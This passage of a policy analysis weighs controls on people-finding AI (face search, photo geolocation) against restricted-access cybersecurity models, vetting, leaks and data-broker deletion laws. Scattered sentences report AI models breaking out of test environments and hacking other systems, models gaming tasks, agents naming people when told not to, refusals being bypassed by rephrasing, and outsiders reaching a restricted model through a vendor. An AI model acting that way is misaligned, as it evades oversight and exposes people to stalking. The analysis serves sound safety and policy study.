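Face search complicates the advice to keep an audit log. A log can use codes in place of names, but this doesn't work directly for faces, because two photos of the same woman produce similar but not identical lists of numbers, and so two different codes. To notice that a user keeps searching for her, the provider has to keep the lists. It can delete the pictures, encrypt the lists and store them for a limited time, but a thief who got the lists could still compare them with other photos.

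### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has a ban that seems to describe PimEyes, though it doesn't cover all face search. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers AI systems that build or enlarge a face recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of face pictures from the web or security cameras. Since 2 February 2025, nobody may sell such a system, put it into service for this purpose or use it.

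| Question | Forbidden | Outside this ban |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Builds or enlarges a face database | Searches a database that already exists |
| Whose faces does it collect? | As many as possible, from anyone | Those of specific people or a group chosen in advance |
| How does it collect them? | With AI | With ordinary software |
| What does it collect? | Faces | Other biometric data, such as voices |

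All the conditions must hold at once. The database can be temporary, and it can have purposes besides face recognition. Posting a selfie on social media doesn't count as agreeing to be in such a database.

The ban is therefore aimed at whoever builds the index. A stalker who uploads a photo doesn't create or expand a database. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, which is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The Future of Privacy Forum sees another possible gap, since police may still be able to search databases built before the ban.

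PimEyes can hardly rely on that gap, because it advertises more than 50 million index updates a day on its home page. Its collection doesn't seem targeted either. The open question is whether PimEyes uses AI to build the index. The Deutscher Bundestag analysis notes that ordinary crawlers can download pictures and that older methods can measure faces without AI. Companies now normally use trained neural networks to turn faces into numbers, so this argument looks weak for a modern face search engine. However, as of January 2026, no EU court had interpreted the ban.

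No German authority has publicly tried to apply the ban to PimEyes. Germany named the Federal Network Agency its regulator for the Act only in the summer of 2026. The agency could open an investigation on its own initiative and demand documents that would settle whether the ban applies. In October it told netzpolitik.org that it had received one complaint about PimEyes, and declined to comment on current or planned proceedings. Köver considers it very likely that the site relies on the banned technology.

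The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, is broader, but its enforcement has gone little better. In July 2020 the activist Matthias Marx complained about PimEyes to the data protection authority in Hamburg. The authority took more than five years to decide, according to *No action taken against PimEyes* by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that supports his case. The authority considered the company's conduct unlawful but only sent an information letter, on the grounds that PimEyes is based in Dubai and doesn't answer. During those years the company also gave addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

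PimEyes describes itself as "GDPR Compliant" on its home page. Marx sued the authority in April 2026. noyb argues that the authority could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against Gobronidze personally. Any of these measures might fail, but the authority can't know without trying.

The German government may also want to use face search itself. Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images* reports that critics of its 2026 police bill fear it could lead to contracts with PimEyes or Clearview. In 2022, PimEyes told the BBC that it worked with police in Germany and three other countries against human trafficking, terrorism and crimes against children, according to Biometric Update's *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK as facial recognition web search options*.

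### Services that closed to the public

Companies can also withhold face search from the public, as Google did from the start. Its former chief executive Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that face search was the only technology the company had built and decided to hold back. This kept stalkers from using Google's version, but PimEyes launched a public face search engine six years later.

Clearview AI at first had looser limits and let investors, their friends and private companies try its app. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the billionaire John Catsimatidis had used it to identify a man he saw on a date with his daughter. In 2022 Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued it under the same Illinois law that PimEyes claimed to respect. Clearview agreed not to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its face database, and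 to stop serving customers in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

Outsiders could enforce the settlement, unlike PimEyes's voluntary exclusion of Illinois. Its effect on stalkers is harder to judge. An ordinary stalker can't open a Clearview account, and a billionaire can no longer get one as a favour. But police kept their access, including the Evansville officer who ran personal searches under a real case number. A Clearview user can also run a search on behalf of a colleague who lacks access, as the New York fire marshal did.

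Closing the service also didn't help the people in the index. Clearview's collection holds 60 billion faces, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. Data protection authorities in Italy, France and the Netherlands fined the company a total of about €70 million between 2022 and 2024 for collecting and processing faces unlawfully. Limiting who may search helps someone less if they mainly object to the company having their face at all, or if they fear the police more than a stranger.

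GeoSpy, which works out where someone took a photo, closed to the public much faster. Daniel Heinen and his brothers built it as a side project and offered it free on Reddit in about 2023. It compares details such as buildings and vegetation with what it has learned from millions of images. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* found that some members of the public had asked for help with stalking specific women. Heinen had pushed back against these requests. The company closed public access in January 2025, after 404 Media contacted him.

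Silverman (2025) writes in *AI-enabled geolocation* that by August the public could still play GeoSpy's location-guessing game, while the paid version was aimed mainly at law enforcement. 404 Media confirmed the first two police customers, the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department, in *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*.

The closure meant Heinen no longer had to judge strangers' requests one by one, and it took an easy tool away from the men who had asked about particular women. It also shut out the amateur investigators who had welcomed GeoSpy on Reddit, some of whom use such tools to check where war videos were filmed. PimEyes has stayed open to the public despite far more criticism, perhaps because it relies on public subscriptions, whereas GeoSpy could sell to police forces.

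Closing a photo-location service probably achieves less than closing a face search engine, because GeoSpy relies on a trained model rather than an index of people, and general chatbots can now locate many photos too. Heinen, who sells GeoSpy, told Silverman that using a chatbot for this is "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel", but a chatbot may be good enough for a stalker who already knows which city a woman lives in.

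## What restricted access to cybersecurity AI shows

PimEyes lets anyone search without checking who they are, while Clearview and GeoSpy have mostly shut the public out. In cybersecurity, AI companies have tried an approach between these two. They give people and organisations that pass a check access to models that refuse fewer requests, then monitor how those users behave. These programmes don't involve finding people, but they face a similar difficulty, because a defender looking for a flaw in software and a criminal looking for a way in may type the same request.

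The most detailed example is OpenAI's Daybreak, which began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model. The company didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could automate over time. In April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Defenders had good reason to apply, since many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

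### From application to approval

Suppose a volunteer who maintains an open-source program wants to search it for security flaws. According to OpenAI, before she can start the identity check, she needs a paid plan and has to turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count, because the secret has to stay on a device that nobody can copy it from.

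Persona, a verification company, runs that check. Biometric Update reports that it uses signals such as the health of her device as well as her government ID. OpenAI then weighs her identity, the risk, her intended use and her "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion follows the logic of differential access. If she fails, she may get another attempt, but support staff can't overrule the decision or tell her which check she failed. Withholding the reason stops impostors from learning how to do better next time, but it also keeps honest applicants from learning what went wrong.

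OpenAI rejects anyone whose verification shows they are under 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Similar rules for people-finding would exclude some people with good reasons to find someone. A 16-year-old threatened by an anonymous account may need to know who is behind it as much as any adult would, and a reporter in an excluded country would have to ask a colleague abroad to run the search.

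If the volunteer turns off the extra protection or no longer has a qualifying key on her account, she can lose her approved access and must verify her identity again and reapply. If she loses her ways of signing in, she can use a recovery key, but she must wait 48 hours to get back in. Support staff can't shorten the process or reset her password, so a thief can't get into her account by phoning them with a false story.

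The identity check has failed at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error and told users to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page what went wrong or how many people lost access.

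Organisations have a different application process, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes as a form, a check on the business by Persona and a review of the company's suitability. An administrator at the company then switches Daybreak on for approved staff or projects. As with Flock, much of the responsibility for individual users therefore passes to their employer, and Flock's record shows that this can fail badly when the employer doesn't check what those users do.

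### What Blue and Red unlock

OpenAI screens cybersecurity requests with separate software and also trains its models to refuse some of them. In August 2026, it introduced two access tiers, Blue and Red. The software no longer screened Blue users' requests, but the model could still refuse them. Red users got access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks.

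The tiers now cover newer models too.

| Model | Ordinary account | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

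The volunteer with Blue access therefore gets the same GPT-6.2 Astra as everyone else. OpenAI had reason to be careful with these models. Axios notes that OpenAI announced the tiers days after delaying the first Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

She can't apply for Red either. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but it now accepts only businesses for Red, apart from a few individuals who have access as an exception. This seems at odds with the company's wish not to decide centrally who may defend themselves. It also suggests that a provider which starts by trusting verified individuals may limit access to institutions as its models get stronger, which would hurt freelance reporters.

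For Red, the organisation must have its staff sign in through a single company-wide login, which lets the employer cut off anyone who leaves. That would have helped in the Georgia case, where a former sheriff's office employee allegedly kept searching for three weeks.

GPT-6 Cyber has more conditions. OpenAI approves each organisation for it separately, and by default accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list, so a stolen password would be of little use anywhere else. Customers whose contracts promise that OpenAI stores nothing generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing before they can use the model through the API. OpenAI had warned in April that it might limit such contracts for its more permissive models, especially where customers came through another company's platform and it could see less about who was using the model and why. A people-finding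 provider would have the same problem with a newspaper that wanted its prompts deleted.

Daybreak is off by default, even for approved users. In OpenAI's coding tool, for example, they have to switch it on before they make a request. If a people-finding service did this, a reporter's ordinary research would stay outside the restricted mode, and reviewers could concentrate on the few occasions when she turned it on to look for a person.

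The other rule limits Daybreak to an organisation's internal work. Customers may not resell it, build it into a product or use it for outside clients, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme for outward-facing services. The rule directly addresses the problem of searches made on someone else's behalf. But the same rule in people-finding would exclude most of the professionals in the example tiers, since process servers, lawyers and private investigators nearly always act for a client.

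### What the 95% figure measures

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test to show what the restricted model adds. The test measured how often each model would respond to advanced requests involving tasks such as getting past a login, gaining higher privileges on a computer and chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
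|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier restricted model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changes the result, because the model still refuses these requests more firmly than any others. Blue is for more routine defensive work, such as checking code or analysing malware.

In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. A security tester might want such a tool to show a company how an intruder could take over its employees' accounts, but a jealous husband might want it to get into his wife's accounts from her laptop.

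The figures measure permission. They show that the restricted model will do what the ordinary one won't, and they can't show how much misuse OpenAI prevented, because that depends on who gets through the check. Suppose that N attackers each send one such request, and that a share q of them have obtained Red access. Then:

harmful requests completed = N × (0.95q + 0.015(1 − q))

With 1,000 attackers and no one getting past the check, the ordinary model would complete 15 requests. If 1% got past it, the total would be about 24, and if 20% did, it would be 202. Giving everyone GPT-5.6-Cyber would bring it to 950. So with the same completion rates (95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 1.5% for the ordinary model), the tier could be nearly as safe as refusing everybody access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, or more than ten times worse, depending on q, the share of attackers who get past the check. OpenAI has not published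 q and may not know it.

The example also overstates how well refusals stop attackers, because it assumes that each attacker tries once, with fixed wording. Real attackers rephrase and try again, and some switch to a different tool.

In a second set of results from the same announcement, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks and at finding new, severe flaws. But it scored worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter reports. On a harder test of attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, the ordinary Sol model with Blue access did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. The two models apparently differ much less in skill than in how often they refuse. Someone who used prompts to get past the ordinary model's refusals would get much of what Red offers without showing a passport, so the identity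 check's effectiveness depends on those refusals.

The standard and credentialed versions would differ even less in people-finding than in cybersecurity. An ordinary agent already has a search tool and can compare profiles, and in *AgentDoxx* some models kept naming people even when told not to. A credentialed tier would offer little extra until the standard version reliably refused to identify people.

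### Controls on the agent

Vetting a user doesn't control what an agent does with that user's permission. OpenAI says that running models with fewer safeguards risks both misuse and misalignment, in which the model pursues something its user didn't intend. It urged customers to have a reviewing program approve risky actions before the agent takes them, and to write down which systems the agent may access.

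By November, OpenAI was promoting GPT-6 Cyber partly on the model's own behaviour. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the launch followed a summer in which AI models had broken out of their test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI said it had trained the new model to be more cautious about users' intent and less likely to game its tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the model is meant to stay within the scope that researchers set.

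An honest process server could have the same trouble if a people-finding agent looked up the defendant's sister, and a better check on the user wouldn't prevent it.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic started with a short list of organisations, whereas OpenAI started by verifying large numbers of people. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and withheld it from general release. Under Project Glasswing it gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to around 40 other organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable.

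Anthropic opened a second route in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's November announcement. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

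Both companies have ended up offering a guarded model to the public and reserving the least guarded one for organisations they have approved. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organisations that had joined its programme by 16 April, five of which were also Glasswing launch partners. Eight of the 17 were banks or investment firms. Organisations that are ready to join on the first day tend to be large, whatever the entry rules are.

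In cybersecurity, passing risky requests to a weaker model is a good alternative to refusing them, because the strongest models can do things that others can't. It would help less with finding people. Models did well in *AgentDoxx* even at low effort, so the weaker model would also have to work without a search tool.

### A leak through a contractor

Glasswing's restrictions failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when a small group of outsiders gained access to the model through an Anthropic vendor's environment. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that the group had been using it regularly.

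Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. Nobody appears to have copied the model, so in Shevlane's terms the controls on use failed but the controls on reproduction worked. The group said it was only curious. Still, Anthropic's careful choice of partners did not keep out people who had never applied.

Every organisation with access adds its own employees, contractors and mistakes. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

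1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

The 2% is invented, but the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of organisations. With 500 police forces, newspapers and law firms in a people-finding programme, a leak somewhere would be almost certain. Even a partner whose staff can be fully trusted as users may monitor its own systems poorly. The provider should plan for a leak by limiting what any one account can retrieve and watching for use from unfamiliar places. It should also test its vendors before launch.

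The intruders used the model regularly for two weeks, a long time for a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. The length of the access matters more than the embarrassment, because a people-finding service with the same gap would have given the intruders every address they asked for.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a much older hacking tool that its maker sells only to vetted customers. Security teams use it to imitate an intruder. It plants a small program on a target's computer, and the program reports to a server that the tester controls. The same abilities make it useful to criminals, who for years have used pirated copies to spread through victims' networks before launching ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays.

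Vetting did little to stop this, because criminals with cracked copies don't get them from the seller. In 2023 the tool's owner, Fortra, sued alongside Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the healthcare industry, and a federal court in New York let them disrupt the servers behind the pirated copies. Microsoft said at the time that ransomware linked to such copies had been used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

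An international police operation followed, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. In July 2024 Europol announced that the operation had flagged 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use of the tool, and that service providers had taken down 593 of them. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It had also seized more than 200 malicious domains.

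An 80% fall is impressive if Fortra's observations are a fair sample, but the count would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their copies better or moved to a rival tool. The improvement came from lawsuits and takedowns about a decade after the product's launch, while the screening of buyers had been in place all along. Screening probably still had some value, because it kept criminals from simply buying the newest version and technical support.

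OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the worst of Fortra's problem by keeping their models on their own servers. An intruder can gain access, as the Mythos group did, but loses it when the company closes the route. A people-finding provider could cut off access to its agent in the same way, but it couldn't stop a customer from passing on an address the agent had already found. Investigators can find and shut down the servers that pirated copies of Cobalt Strike have to contact, but they would have no equivalent way to stop a stalker from using an address, which doesn't require an internet connection.

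### Counts of misuse and of fixes

If restricted access works, the companies running it should eventually be able to show fewer attacks or more repaired flaws. So far they have published more about repairs than about attacks.

OpenAI's August announcement and applicant guides don't include the number of people refused, accounts banned or approved users caught misusing a model, and even PimEyes discloses more. Private AI companies also don't have to answer public records requests, so outsiders may never learn as much about Daybreak's users as they have about Georgia's police.

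Evidence of defensive gains is easier to find but harder to interpret. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber on Chrome's JavaScript engine and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. It reported them to Google, which fixed the serious flaw that an attacker would exploit first. OpenAI also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database, and over 400 in the core of an operating system that could let a user gain higher privileges. In August, it was still working with others to disclose and repair these.

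Those results are real, but they came from OpenAI's own researchers, who would have had the model even without an access programme. In April the company also credited its Codex Security tool with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of serious flaws, but the tool had launched as a separate product, so the fixes aren't evidence of what Blue or Red added.

The evidence from outside customers is thinner. Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks of occasional effort. SpecterOps had early access as a partner, and OpenAI chose the quotation. In June, an outside review by the research group Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

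OpenAI has also funded the programme. It committed $10 million in credits to defenders in April, and its *Daybreak* now offers $1 billion. The credits show how much defensive work OpenAI is willing to subsidise, but not how much they have produced.

Better figures would be easy to define. OpenAI could publish the number of confirmed cases of misuse per 1,000 approved accounts, how long each took to detect, and how many flaws Red customers had reported and fixed. It could also let outsiders test its approval process by submitting false applications. In April, OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and Britain access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards, but evaluating the model doesn't show whether an impostor could get approved to use it.

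### How far the comparison with people-finding goes

Daybreak shows that a company can restrict access to an AI model through a large identity and approval system, revise that system every few weeks and still find customers. This is fairly strong evidence that similar controls are feasible for people-finding. It is harder to tell whether they would protect the person someone is looking for, and most differences between cybersecurity and people-finding make such protection less likely.

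| | Security testing | People-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give permission | The system's owner | The person sought, who often can't be asked |
| What a good search leads to | A repair | An address in someone's hands |
| Who benefits from the repair | Everyone who uses the software | Usually only the searcher |
| How to undo a disclosure | Patch the flaw | Move house |

Permission is the clearest difference between cybersecurity and people-finding. OpenAI lets customers use Daybreak only on systems they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. A tester can support a claim of permission with a signed contract, or by placing an agreed code on the website, which is how Let's Encrypt checks that someone controls a site. OpenAI's guides don't describe such a check for every target, and the company lists legal attestations and monitoring among its controls. The programme therefore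 seems to rely partly on the user's word even where proof is available, and a people-finding provider would have to rely on it more.

The second difference is that honest use of cybersecurity AI can offset misuse, while honest use of people-finding AI does not. When a defender finds a flaw in Chrome and Google repairs it, the repair also protects people from attackers who never used an AI model. It can therefore make sense to admit many defenders even if a few criminals get in with them, because each additional defender may remove a flaw those criminals would have used. When a bank finds a debtor, even for a proper reason, nobody else becomes harder for a stalker to find.

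Patching is slower and riskier than this suggests. Many organisations take months to install a repair, and a list of 400 unrepaired flaws would help any thief who got hold of it. But the flaws can eventually be repaired, whereas an abuse survivor whose new address has leaked has to move again and perhaps change jobs and schools, and the next address may leak too.

Identity checks may also deter hackers better than stalkers. Ransomware gangs often work from abroad under false names and want to avoid showing a passport and a live face. They can forge or borrow an identity, but that costs money and might expose them. Some stalkers don't mind being identified, as Amy Boyer's killer showed.

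Intrusions also usually take many steps. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit, get inside the network and move around it, and OpenAI's monitoring might flag a request for help with any of these steps. Monitoring has far fewer chances to detect a stalker who needs only one answer.

Structured access is in one respect easier for people-finding than for cybersecurity. Most users of a security model need its full strength, because a vague explanation of a flaw is of little use to them. Many people looking for someone can manage with less than they ask for, so the provider doesn't need to trust them nearly as much.

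The comparison fits self-search best. A woman checking what strangers can find about her can prove that she is the target, as a company can prove that it owns a server. Getting her address taken off a people-search site is about the closest thing people-finding has to a patch. A provider could copy Glasswing's head start by opening self-search six months before letting any professional look for other people. That would give her time to have her details removed before process servers could search for her, but only if the sites did as she asked and didn't list her again.

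## Where blocked users can go instead

A stalker whom an AI company turns away can still pay a people-search site a few dollars for the address he wanted. If he does, the company's checks have delayed him without protecting anyone. The value of any control on people-finding therefore depends on displacement, meaning whether blocked users switch to another tool.

### How much a block prevents

A simple formula shows how displacement reduces the benefit:

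attempts prevented = N × s × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of harmful attempts, s is the share the provider stops, and d is the share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere. Suppose a provider stops 800 of 1,000 harmful attempts. If 60% of the 800 succeed elsewhere, it has prevented 320. If 20% do, it has prevented 640.

If 60% of blocked attempts move to other routes, the provider can prevent at most 400 of the 1,000 attempts, even if it blocks them all. Beyond a certain point, making those other routes harder to use would protect more people than stricter identity checks would.

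The remaining 200 attempts get past the provider's own checks. Some come from insiders, who don't need a substitute and can be caught only by reviewing the log.

A provider can't measure d from its own records, because it sees the refusal but not what the user does next. The share probably varies with the task. Someone in the United States who has a name and wants an address has plenty of alternatives, while someone who has only a dozen anonymous forum posts has fewer, because people-search sites need a name to search.

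### Four substitutes

| Substitute | Price | Skill needed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model with a search tool | Probably a few dollars a search | Some programming, unless someone else has packaged it | Close to the best closed models |
| Face search engine | Basic search free, more results for a fee | None | Good, but lookalikes turn up |
| People-search site | A few dollars or less | None | Often a current address, sometimes an old one |
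| Hired investigator | Roughly $400, going by one case from 1999 | None | Can phone or visit people, but may ask questions |

Open-weight models were among the most accurate in *AgentDoxx*, so a user who switches to one loses little accuracy. They also tend to be cheaper. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

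The weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, which is far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Most people would use a copy hosted by a company, which could refuse requests or log them. But anyone who can rent enough computing power can run their own copy, remove its safeguards and keep no log.

Face search needs no technical skill. FaceCheck.ID, whose operator gives Belize as its location, lets visitors upload a photo after they agree to its terms. Users who buy credits can see up to three times as many images per search, and developers can connect other software to the site through its API. PimEyes tells its users to search only for themselves, but FaceCheck.ID uses the slogan "Who's This Guy? Let's FaceCheck Him!" to promote searches for other people.

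The site scores each match from 50 to 100, calls anything below 70 weak, and warns that many unrelated people look alike. A blocked user may end up with a tool that makes more mistakes, and if they angrily accuse a lookalike, the block has moved the harm to a bystander.

For a stalker who knows his target's name, the closest substitute is a people-search site, which is cheap and needs no AI. Criminals also sell lookups through stolen broker accounts for about $15.

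Hiring an investigator costs more than using a people-search website. Amy Boyer's killer paid Docusearch $204 in 1999, or about $400 in today's money. Unlike a website, an investigator who meets a client can notice that the client seems obsessed.

### How far open models trail

A company that restricts a new skill gains only the time open-weight models need to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that time by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index of general ability.

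Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were also about two to six months behind at release.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla calculates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can handle. The gap is wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places the top open model six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to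 ten at the start of 2025.

In cybersecurity, defenders can use those months to repair software. The head start seems to be over for identifying people from their posts, since open models already do it about as well as closed ones. A better closed model wouldn't bring it back, because the open ones would still be good enough for a stalker. The lag may still matter for working out where a photo was taken, since a closed model ranked first in each of the four tests described earlier.

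### Removing a skill before release

Before giving Kimi K3.1 Pro away, Moonshot tried to make its hacking skills harder to misuse by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The company ran its own test of how well several models could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
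|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, presumably because it learned much of what it needs from ordinary programming. An attacker who wants the removed capabilities can download DeepSeek's model instead, which is another example of displacement. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded.

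People-finding would be harder to cut out than cyberattack material, which is a recognisable category with its own code and vocabulary. People-finding is mostly ordinary search and reasoning, which a model learns from almost everything it does. Moonshot writes on its product site, Kimi, that it trained K3.1 Pro across "hundreds of downstream domains", and it promotes the model for financial research. A model that can work out who owns a company from scattered filings can also identify a person from a few details, such as a nurse in a port city who keeps greyhounds.

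Developers could filter home addresses and other details of private individuals out of a model's training data. This would make it harder to identify people from the model's memory alone, but it would do little once the model has a search tool. Developers could also leave out examples of doxxing, but that would barely limit a model that can already do the research.

Whoever runs an open-weight model writes its instructions and can retrain it to stop refusing. Training the model to refuse is therefore a limited safeguard, although it is easier and Kimi K3 mostly followed the instruction in *AgentDoxx* not to identify anyone.

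Moonshot's comparison suggests a good experiment. A developer could train two versions of a model, one on data without personal details and doxxing material, and test both on *AgentDoxx* with and without search. I would expect the filtered version to score clearly lower only without search.

### Deleting the data

If a broker deletes an address, closed agents, open agents and human customers can no longer get it from that broker. Controls on data therefore reduce displacement, d, and they work against people who would never have applied for a credential. In the example above, cutting d from 60% to 20% would double the number of attempts prevented without any change to the provider's checks.

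California has the largest test so far. On 1 January 2026 its privacy agency, CalPrivacy, launched the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one person's deletion request to more than 600 registered data brokers. Residents prove that they live in the state and enter details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, which the platform turns into scrambled codes. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the codes, compare them with codes made from their own records, and delete what matches within 45 days, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

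The identity check also avoids some of the dangers of collecting documents. A separate state system verifies residency, and DROP stores only the result.

Brokers must also keep the list of requests and screen newly collected records against it before selling them, according to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*. This may be the most useful part for an abuse survivor, because a request she files before moving should also cover her new address if the broker can match the record to the details she gave.

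Early results look good. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 Californians had signed up by the beginning of October. For 99% of users, at least one broker had deleted their information, and for 70%, at least 100 brokers had. By 24 November the agency counted over 600,000 users, with an average of more than 200 deletions each.

These figures come from the brokers. Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print*, a column for the privacy app Sirveil, that a broker can truthfully report a record as deleted while keeping backup copies and any data that the law exempts. Independent audits don't start until 2028, but journalists may check compliance sooner. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked residents to help test whether brokers comply.

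For people-finding, whether a stranger can still find the address matters more than the number of deletions. DROP leaves two large gaps because it doesn't reach sites that never registered and brokers may keep publicly available information, such as data from public records. People-search sites get many of their addresses from those records. 600,000 people are only about 1.5% of the state's population, so DROP doesn't yet protect most targets.

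A simple check would be to search for a few hundred volunteers by name, on people-search sites and with an AI agent, before they file a deletion request and again three months later. If the later searches still found their current addresses, 200 deletions each would not have helped them much.

### Laws that protect addresses

Some American states let certain people demand that businesses stop disclosing their addresses. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a disgruntled lawyer murdered a judge's son and shot her husband at her home, according to EPIC's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp., et al. v. We Inform LLC, et al*. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that the law lets police officers, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families ask private businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers.

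The law does not protect an abuse survivor who has none of these jobs and no close relative who does. It may also not last, because data brokers argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing them for publishing true information.

A federal district court sided with Daniel's Law in April. The federal appeals court hearing the brokers' challenge asked the New Jersey Supreme Court what state of mind a business must have to be liable. On 12 August, the state court answered that none is required, as Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026) summarises. A broker can therefore lose a case without any proof that it was at fault.

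That reading makes the law tougher on brokers and harder to defend. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* think the reading probably doomed the law. The appeals court has not yet ruled, but it has refused to pause the exchange of evidence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

Another appeals court struck down West Virginia's version on 27 October. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the judges found it restricted speech based on its content and made brokers liable in too many circumstances. The law let officials sue a business without first telling it that it was sharing their data. The judges called the law notably different from those of more than a dozen other states, so a law that requires officials to make a request before suing might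 survive.

If such laws survive, they could also affect AI companies. A provider that wanted to honour officials' requests would need a way to recognise the people covered. A plain list of judges' addresses would be very useful to an attacker, so scrambled codes like California's would be safer.

### Limits on search services

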